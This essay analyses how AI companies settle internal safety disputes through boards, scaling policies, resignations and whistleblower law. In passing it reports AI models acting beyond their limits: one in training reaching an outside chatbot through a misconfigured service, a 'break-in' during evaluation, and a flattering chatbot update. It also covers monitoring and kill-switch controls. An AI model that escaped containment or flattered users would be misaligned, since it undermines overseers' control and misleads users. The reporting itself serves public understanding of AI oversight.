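The most important addition is the review before staff can use a model. A model can do far more damage once it moves from a sealed environment to the company's own code, and a research team eager to use its best model may not see this as a launch. OpenAI now first tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether people can monitor it reliably.

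Some of the new rules also allow a model to be stopped without anyone having to win an argument first. On 20 September a model in training used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. Under the new rules, a training job stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output from a central control room within 35 seconds, even if the researchers who wrote the program did not include a way to stop it.

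Judgement still matters at the reviews, however. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if staff disagree, the advisory group decides. OpenAI's leaders appointed that group, so it may find it hard to approve disclosures that would embarrass them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

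Anthropic went further than its rivals in 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with their abilities. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and testing at each level. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and had to inform the board and the Trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

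The policy did lead to action in May 2025. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the third level's protections for the first time, including filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. But about a week before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it covered less of the risk of theft by insiders. There may have been good technical reasons for this, because it is very hard to stop a skilled employee who works with the weights every day. Still, a standard is less useful for settling disputes if the company can change it just before it applies.

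In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development on its own only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone if it stopped training while its competitors carried on.

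Kaplan's argument is serious, and OpenAI has kept a similar option to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. But these exceptions apply when a competitor is close and executives want to hurry, which is when safety staff most need a rule. The board that approved the revision included several members whom the Trust had chosen. This shows that outside appointments won't necessarily preserve a strict rule, though it doesn't prove that the Trust failed, since its directors may have agreed with Kaplan.

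Anthropic still delayed training a model that November, nine months after weakening the promise. Its leaders can evidently hold back without a strict rule, but a safety researcher who wanted a delay they opposed would have less to appeal to than in 2023.

### Which disputes reach these bodies?

Boards and written rules deal mainly with possible catastrophes and the future of the whole company. Most of the disputes described so far were about budgets, measures of success and dates:

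| Dispute | Who settled it | What a board or rule contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's compute, 2023–24 | Research and technology executives | A public promise that no outside body enforced |
| One week of tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | A duty to test, but no minimum time |
| The flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Managers | Nothing known |
| DeepMind's limits on publishing, 2025 | The laboratory's leaders | Nothing known |
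| ChatGPT's target of 5 per cent more daily users, 2025 | The head of ChatGPT | Nothing known |
| Astra's hacking abilities, 2026 | OpenAI's leaders | A danger threshold that required safeguards |

The flattering update shows how the gap arises. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework that same month. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The revision removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, which already prohibited flattery.

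The May 2026 framework has a lower bar, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must come from a single incident, so harm spread across thousands of separate conversations would not count. The framework does include "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI mostly uses the term for organised campaigns to influence the public. The company thinks monitoring after launch is usually a better defence against these campaigns than testing beforehand.

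There are good reasons to keep boards out of everyday decisions. Part-time directors would probably do a bad job of choosing the weights on a reward signal, and rules that fixed every team's budget would be outdated within months.

But routine decisions can create a catastrophic risk, and a board that waits for such a risk to reach its agenda will miss them. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had not run its usual monitors of the models' reasoning on the evaluation. Staff then let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July. Each of these decisions probably looked like a technical matter for a team with work to finish. Together they led to what OpenAI called a "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

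The pattern also has exceptions, which did not require a catastrophe first. The safety committee's requests for more data changed launch dates, which product teams care about a lot. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model designed for very long tasks after the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new tests from these failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

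Astra is the strongest case for written rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development as well as at launch. When early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI cited the threshold as one of its reasons for slowing down. The company had decided more than a year earlier that hacking mattered and where to set the limit, so safety staff didn't have to settle either question in the middle of an argument.

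The framework contained no specific safeguards for Critical models, though OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was working on a new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. According to Not For Private Gain, the company still hadn't published the update by then and was improvising the necessary protections. The rule did get OpenAI to slow down, but it left the company's leaders to decide what would be enough to resume.

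### Why a mission might drift

Even a well-designed structure may weaken over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that investors and employees who own shares will pull companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic towards profit, despite the commitments in their founding documents. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who showed in 2017 how a company can become less moral than the people who own it.

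Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders. A risky launch would bring in $1 billion, or $1 million for each of them, but would do $2 billion of harm to other people. The shareholders care somewhat about that harm, and each counts a dollar of it as a loss of one cent. If they vote on the launch, each compares a $1 million gain with harm that weighs on them like a $20 million loss, and they reject it.

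Now a buyer who intends to go ahead with the launch offers each shareholder $500,000 more than the shares are worth. One person's sale hardly affects whether the takeover succeeds, so each feels responsible for only a thousandth of the harm, which bothers them about as much as losing $20,000 would. They all sell and the launch happens, even though nobody's values have changed.

A hostile buyer couldn't take over OpenAI by buying shares, because the Foundation appoints the directors no matter who owns the rest. The Trust was meant to give Anthropic similar protection. If these companies drift from their missions, the pressure will probably come from people whose money or work they can't do without. Each of the 700 OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter could feel that one more name made little difference.

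Investors have used this kind of pressure openly. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which could fall to $20 billion if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's argument at the Musk trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. He may be right, given the price of chips. If so, the drift began with the decision to build the most advanced models, since a mission that costs hundreds of billions of dollars needs investors who expect a return.

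The theory predicts the direction of change better than its extent. OpenAI planned to free its business entirely from the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, who had no shares to protect. Both OpenAI and Anthropic put off valuable work in 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public or just after doing so. Hart and Zingales's model doesn't account for safety failures that cost shareholders money, which can push a company the other way. Complaints from inside both companies show that staff with shares don't all behave as the theory predicts.

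OpenAI's Foundation will fund its charitable work from its stake in the company, which is worth close to $200 billion, so it has its own reason to want growth. A launch that raised OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would give the Foundation about $2 billion more for that work, and its directors have to disregard that gain when they decide whether the launch is safe.

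## What can staff do when they are overruled?

Most disputes inside AI companies never reach a board, and written rules usually leave the final decision to executives. Staff who lose an argument can leave or keep objecting. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices "exit" and "voice" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Managers pay more attention to objections from people who might leave. But the people who care most about an organisation's standards are often the first to go, so fewer people remain to object. Hirschman thought loyalty was useful because it keeps such people around long enough to try to change things.

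### Leaving to build a rival

The most consequential departure created a new company. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues quit to form Anthropic in 2021, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). There they controlled the budget, hiring and release rules.

Brookings argues that start-ups founded by departing staff show that a different approach can work, and so put pressure on the companies their founders left. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. But Anthropic also became OpenAI's competitor, and Claude's progress was one of the reasons for OpenAI's "code red" in 2025. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous.

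Few people can leave to start their own AI company. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to Brookings, so founders need rich investors. Those investors may later press for the same kind of launches that the founders left to avoid.

### The departures of 2024

OpenAI had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence in early 2024 and about 16 by August, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

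Kokotajlo suspected that most of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building such a system and wasn't ready for it, but he couldn't speak for everyone. John Schulman, who left that August for Anthropic, said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, though he may have been being polite about a company he had co-founded. We can't tell from the number of departures how many people left in protest.

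The count also covers only staff who worked on future systems. Other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of current models, and the company told Goldman it was proud of its record. Critics such as Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, think the danger from future systems is overhyped, so in their view the company lost little. But Goldman points out that the researchers working on future systems developed some of the best ways to stop today's models from writing malware or helping with biological weapons.

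News coverage of the February 2026 resignations grouped together even more varied complaints. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. According to the radio station KFGO, one had left OpenAI after two years because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT had "a potential for manipulating users". She objected to how the company made money, not to the power of its models. In the same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". If her account is right, her firing shows what can happen to staff who voice objections, but on OpenAI's account it had nothing to do with safety.

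### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. In posts on X, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon said that both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't claim it was fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. He objected to the race itself, so Anthropic couldn't have satisfied him by fixing a product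 or repeating a test.

Coxon was not an alignment researcher, and he seems to have worked at Anthropic only briefly. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would mean he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. But people who knew the company better backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the company was doing what it could, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Nobody can check Hubinger's personal estimate of the risk. His statement that Anthropic had no plan is stronger evidence, because planning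 for alignment is part of his job.

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Paddo thinks the difference came from colleagues who confirmed Coxon's story while still employed. Their confirmation probably helped, but Coxon also posted weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when the public was already worried, and minutes after the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him.

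Amodei responded within days with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment (reported in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

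Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had written that a solution might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Only one of the three steps in Amodei's essay was a commitment by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic would let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company. The other two steps were requests to the rest of the industry.

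Coxon probably didn't change Amodei's mind in four days. Amodei had signed the July statement on pacing AI development, and an essay that commits a company to admit outsiders takes time to prepare. Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared, or made it harder for Anthropic to back out of the commitment later.

### The price of speaking after leaving

A resignation attracts more attention when the person leaving can explain it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to give up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

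An agreement like this lets employees leave but makes it expensive for them to speak out. The cost is highest for long-serving employees, who own the most shares and often know the most. The agreement also distorts the public record, because outsiders can't tell whether former employees are silent because they are content or because they signed.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Someone at OpenAI had written the terms and used them to pressure people who were leaving, even if Altman signed the documents without reading them closely. Within about a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

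In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for "a right to warn", which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

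That last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who loses an argument will often feel that the process has failed. A company couldn't protect its security if each of several thousand people could make that judgement alone. But without an outside channel, the company decides whether it has dealt with criticism of itself properly. An independent body with access to secrets would address much of this concern, since staff could appeal to it without going public.

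### A petition that the bosses signed

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement on slowing AI development, took the unusual step of addressing the US government instead of their employers. Several of their bosses signed too, including Amodei and Mark Chen. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

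This support made the statement safe to sign, which partly explains why more than 1,000 people signed it. But the statement contained no requests to the companies themselves, and some signatories wanted more. Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

Schulman also thought the statement would create common knowledge. A researcher who worries about the pace may stay quiet if she thinks she is alone. Once she sees a thousand names, she knows that many colleagues agree, and they know that she knows. This makes the next objection less risky, and may be one reason Anthropic staff felt able to support Coxon six weeks later.

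Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but Mark Zuckerberg published his opposition to the idea the same day. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he has less reason than other chief executives to fear a revolt. He also pays top researchers a great deal, which may persuade them to stay even if they disagree with him.

### Why some researchers get a hearing

Researchers at OpenAI say they have changed company policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a Californian bill on independent audits.

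OpenAI said instead that its positions depend on what its technology can do and how fast it is advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash, and had decided to shape regulation they expected anyway. All these pressures pushed the companies in the same direction in 2026, so it's hard to say how much the researchers added. Their influence is easiest to believe in the case of the donation, because they had attacked that particular group and the decision was up to one man who worked with them.

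Staff have power because their skills are scarce. An experienced technologist cited in the Brookings essay said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Curi reports that companies have offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

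Invented figures can show how much difference scarcity makes. Suppose each week's delay to a new model costs a company $10 million, and anyone whose request the company refuses has a 30 per cent chance of leaving.

| Who asks | What the company loses if they leave | Most it would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model researcher | Two weeks' delay, $20 million | $6 million |
| A safety tester | The cost of hiring a replacement, $0.5 million | $150,000 |
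| A whole testing team, acting together | Four weeks' delay, because the release review needs their tests, $40 million | $12 million |

The company would agree to a half-week delay costing $5 million for the researcher but not for the tester, even if the tester had much better evidence. Ethics staff are in an even worse position when a launch doesn't require their work, because a product team may launch sooner without them. In 2020, Timnit Gebru set conditions for staying at Google, and Google treated this as a resignation.

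The testing team has power only because a rule requires its work and its members act together. A company could weaken it by automating the tests or changing the rule. Well-known safety researchers also have influence because their departure can alarm customers or investors. It can also make model researchers, who are hard to replace, think about leaving, but that leverage depends on whether the model researchers care.

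Even Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, couldn't get the compute he wanted from the company, and he left. Brookings notes that a single employee may be unable to stop a release, because the leaders control the budget and can replace people who resign. The concessions that Curi describes, on donations and state laws, were also easier for OpenAI to make than a long delay to a model would be.

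This leverage may not last. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If models can do the work of scarce researchers, executives will have less reason to fear losing them, just when many of those researchers think objections will matter most.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

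All three had posted often about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The researchers denied wrongdoing in a letter they published on 8 October. They had already sent it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. They said the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

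Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports his reply that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

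OpenAI responded the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers shared or what harm this did, and Korbak says he was told no more than the public. A company recovering from a break-in has good reason to be strict, since details of how it monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. Many other employees criticised OpenAI that autumn and kept their jobs, which counts against the idea that it was simply punishing critics. But a company that wanted to discourage critics without saying so could enforce a confidentiality rule against a few of them and ignore the same conduct by others.

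Comparing their treatment with that of other staff would help most. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if product staff had sent similar material to outside partners without approval and received only a warning, and much stronger if it had dismissed them too. METR could also say what it received, if its agreement with OpenAI allowed this.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. He had also sent directors a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns. The two disputes suggest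 at least that OpenAI and its safety researchers disagree about what staff may discuss with outsiders. Clearer written rules would protect both sides, since an honest researcher would know when to ask permission.

People who work with evaluators every day can't know which conversation might end their careers unless OpenAI tells them what the three did. Whoever was right, the cautious response is to share less, even of the material an evaluator needs.

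### Which disclosures does the law protect?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to protect safety staff at developers of the most advanced models. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company can't punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one.

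The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI model giving help with a biological weapon. Because the law limits who may report, what they may report and to whom, it does not cover many of the disputes between research and product teams.

| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
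|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that a model could help someone build a biological weapon | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| A safety tester tells her manager that the company skipped a test its published framework requires | Probably, because breaking the framework can break the law |
| A safety tester sends the same evidence to METR or a newspaper | No |
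| A pre-training researcher tells the attorney general about the same danger | Probably not, if safety isn't part of his job |
| A policy researcher reports that a chatbot encourages lonely users to depend on it | Not usually, because the harm isn't a single catastrophe |

Korbak's conversations with METR would therefore fall outside SB 53, even if everything he says about them is true. Coxon's posts would too.

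The law is more useful for reports made inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and pass reports to directors and officers at least every quarter. These rules could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who learned by chance from an employee about one unapproved test. An employee can sue if the company punishes her for a protected report. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

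Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who tell the government or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or regulation. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, so Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company went public. A researcher could use the federal law if she believed the company had misled investors about its safety tests, but not if it had disclosed that the tests were weak.

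European Union law can also protect workers who make public disclosures, for instance when they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. Since August 2026, this protection has applied to disclosures about breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the leading American companies employ most of their researchers outside the EU.

These laws give little protection to staff who think a lawful decision is reckless. Legislators would find it hard to protect them without also protecting anyone who leaks a trade secret out of a sincere but mistaken fear. But they could protect confidential reports to a qualified public body under a lower standard of proof, since a false alarm there would do the company little harm.

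### What happens to the company they leave?

Staff who resign signal to outsiders that something may be wrong, but they also leave fewer objectors inside the company. If half of a 30-person safety group opposes a launch and 14 of those 15 opponents resign, only one of the remaining 16 people opposes it. Opposition has fallen from 50 per cent to 6 per cent without anyone changing their mind. A manager who then polls the group may sincerely conclude that her experts support the launch.

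Kokotajlo similarly warned Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so staff naturally conclude that their company winning would be good for humanity. He also thought he should have left earlier. His decision to leave is easier to understand if managers were already ignoring him, because he would then have given up little influence by going.

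The loss is smaller for the industry as a whole. Leike, Schulman and Andrea Vallone all went from OpenAI to Anthropic, where they could continue similar work. But if OpenAI was less careful than Anthropic, these moves took safety expertise away from the company that needed it more.

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements is the best evidence that a departure changed a decision. Kokotajlo left, refused to sign the agreement and talked about it, and OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the press reports. The complaint was specific, documents proved it, and fixing it didn't delay a model. Employees also had a personal interest in the outcome, because the terms threatened their own shares.

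Leike's resignation had a more mixed result. OpenAI closed his team instead of giving it more compute. By the end of May 2024 it had announced a new Safety and Security Committee, which later became the board body that asked for two delays. The resignations may have prompted OpenAI to create the committee, but the company had been rebuilding its board since Altman's return and may already have planned it.

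Coxon's case is harder to judge. Anthropic delayed its next model less than three months after he left, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Records of when Anthropic's leaders first discussed a delay would show whether the idea came before Coxon's resignation, but not whether the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed had more influence on the decision.

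## Why do theories of governance give so little guidance?

Boards, written rules and resignations have settled some disputes at AI companies, usually after something went wrong. Academic theories of how to run an organisation go back more than half a century, and managers might hope for more help from them. One test case can show what each offers. A company has a new version of its chatbot ready, which users in an A/B test liked and came back to more often. The company's expert testers object to it but can't yet prove that it does harm, and a rival will launch a competing model next week.

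This is roughly the position OpenAI was in before the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, with a rival's launch date added. The models of multitask incentives and of formal and real authority help to explain why usage figures tend to prevail in such arguments, but a manager also needs to know when those figures should prevail.

### Owners and managers

Agency theory, which the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in 1976, deals with people who run a business on someone else's behalf. A manager who owns the whole company bears the full cost of every dollar she wastes, but one who owns 1 per cent of it bears only a cent. The other owners can watch her more closely or pay her more when the company does well, but both cost money and neither completely removes the conflict of interest.

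Suppose launching the chatbot would earn $20 million but bring expected legal costs of $70 million. The head of product owns 0.1 per cent of the shares and will get a $200,000 bonus if usage rises. The launch would cost her $50,000 as a shareholder, so she gains $150,000 by going ahead, while the owners lose $50 million. Under agency theory, the company should link her bonus to its value instead of to usage, which is useful advice for a company that sets a target of 5 per cent more daily users.

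Even if the heads of product and testing both want only what is best for the owners after the company has fixed the bonus, they can still disagree. If the testers expect legal costs of $70 million and the product team expects $2 million, the testers will want to wait and the product team will want to launch. Agency theory can't help a chief executive decide which estimate to believe.

It also works best when the owners want something simple, such as a higher share price. OpenAI's Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, has a mission to benefit humanity. Even an executive who fully obeyed the Foundation would have to work out whether a more engaging chatbot serves that mission.

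### Whose interests count?

Stakeholder theory, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman developed in the 1980s, requires managers to consider every group that can affect the business or be affected by it. In the test case, these groups include users who enjoy the chatbot, users it might harm, their families, the testers and the shareholders. An A/B test covers only the users, and users harmed by the chatbot count as satisfied if they keep coming back.

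Jensen argued in 2001 that nobody can maximise two things at once, and that stakeholder theorists refuse to say how managers should trade off one group's interests against another's. Suppose launching now scores 8 for usage and 3 for safety, while waiting scores 5 and 7. Launching wins by 6.5 to 5.6 if safety counts for 30 per cent of the total, but waiting wins by 6.2 to 5 if it counts for 60 per cent. Without an agreed weight, a manager can justify whichever decision she already preferred.

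Jensen wanted companies to maximise their total market value instead. He argued that this is best for society when there are no monopolies and no externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside the deal. His rule does produce an answer in the test case. But much of the harm from a chatbot can fall on people the company will never compensate, so his second condition doesn't hold and the answer may be bad for society.

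*Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”* (Freeman, Wicks and Parmar, 2004) replied to a similar criticism by Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen. It called the worry about conflicts between stakeholders "overblown", and pointed out that managers who put shareholders first also have to persuade staff, customers and suppliers to cooperate. It argued that the world was too complicated for a single objective, so managers had to use their judgement. It also warned that a manager whose only duty is to make money will find it easier to excuse harm to everybody else.

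Freeman and colleagues offer something close to a rule, which is that managers should resolve conflicts so that no group abandons the business or turns to politicians for protection. This rule would have counted against the GPT-4o update, since angry users forced OpenAI to withdraw it within days. But the rule favours groups that can threaten to leave. A user whose delusions the chatbot encourages may not want to leave, and a company will worry more about losing a leading model researcher than about losing a tester.

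Sundaram and Inkpen replied in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”: A Reply* that their critics had failed to offer "an empirically supportable alternative theory". They had a point, because Freeman and colleagues relied on examples of successful companies, including Google, and listed Merck among those that had worked out whose values should count. Later that year, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Examples of admired companies are weak evidence for a theory, even though one scandal doesn't refute it.

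### Departments that ought to differ

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School studied the problem from inside the company, comparing six organisations in a 1967 article. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, they argued that a company performs well when its departments are as different, and as well coordinated, as its environment requires. A research department may need long deadlines and loose rules, while a factory needs short deadlines and strict ones. In the plastics industry, the best companies had departments that differed sharply and worked together well.

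The successful companies often assigned particular people, whom Lawrence and Lorsch called integrators, to link departments. According to Buteau in *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, the best integrators owed their influence to their knowledge rather than their rank. These companies also brought conflicts into the open instead of smoothing them over or letting the more powerful side win.

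This is good practical advice for the test case. The company should find someone who understands both the usage data and the model's behaviour, and have that person go through the disagreement with both teams before the launch, rather than try to make its testers think like product managers. OpenAI has mostly linked its teams through rank, for example by making one vice-president responsible for both research and safety. She may also have the knowledge, but the theory gives no reason to expect the title to be enough.

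The harder problem is how the integrator would know what to recommend. Lawrence and Lorsch judged companies by their economic performance, and a plastics company's bad choices would eventually reduce its sales. But a chatbot company's sales can rise even when its well-coordinated teams launch a harmful product.

### Separate units for new work

Another group of theorists recommends keeping new and existing business apart. O’Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They compared four ways of organising the work:

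| Where the company put the project | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A separate unit with close links to senior executives | 15 | More than 90% |
| The existing departments | 7 | About 25% |
| A team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
| An independent team without executive support | 4 | None |

The difference is very large, but executives may have given separate units to the projects they already believed in. Eight projects switched to the separate-unit design partway through, and seven of them then did much better. This is better evidence, though companies often changed other things as well.

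USA Today made several changes at once when it reorganized its online news service, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The newspaper launched the service in 1995 with its own staff on a separate floor. Print still took most of the money, and the online unit ran short of cash and lost talented people, much as happened to long-term researchers at OpenAI. In 2000 Tom Curley, the paper's president, kept the units separate but replaced the head of the online service, dismissed executives who opposed his plan, and paid the remaining executives a shared bonus for growth across print, online and television.

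This research offers clear advice for long-term work. A separate laboratory needs its own culture and a powerful executive who will defend its budget. In 1991, the president of Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker, went further by cancelling dozens of small projects and putting the whole corporate research budget into six ambitious ones.

The advice is much weaker for the test case. O'Reilly and Tushman found that separate units had no advantage when the innovation was meant to replace an existing product, and a new version of a chatbot usually replaces the old one. A shared bonus for growth might even make matters worse by giving the testers a financial reason to approve the launch. At Ciba Vision, an executive who knew the old business well handled conflicts between it and the new units, but the study doesn't provide a method that another executive could copy. According to a later O'Reilly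 study of 13 organisations, summarised in EAPAD's *Charles A. O'Reilly*, researchers had not yet specified how senior managers move resources between old and new business.

### One organisation with two aims

Some organisations have had both a social and a commercial aim from the start. In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two of them, the Bolivian lenders Banco Solidario and Los Andes. Both lenders made small loans to poor entrepreneurs and needed to make a profit. Former social workers wanted to help more entrepreneurs borrow, former bankers wanted to be sure of repayment, and the two groups clashed.

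*Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) describes how Los Andes tried to avoid the clash by hiring university graduates with almost no work experience, training them to care about both aims, and rewarding them for both. An AI company can't easily copy this, because it needs people with rare technical skills who already have firm opinions. Battilana and Dorado also concluded that hiring and training can reduce such tensions only to a limited extent.

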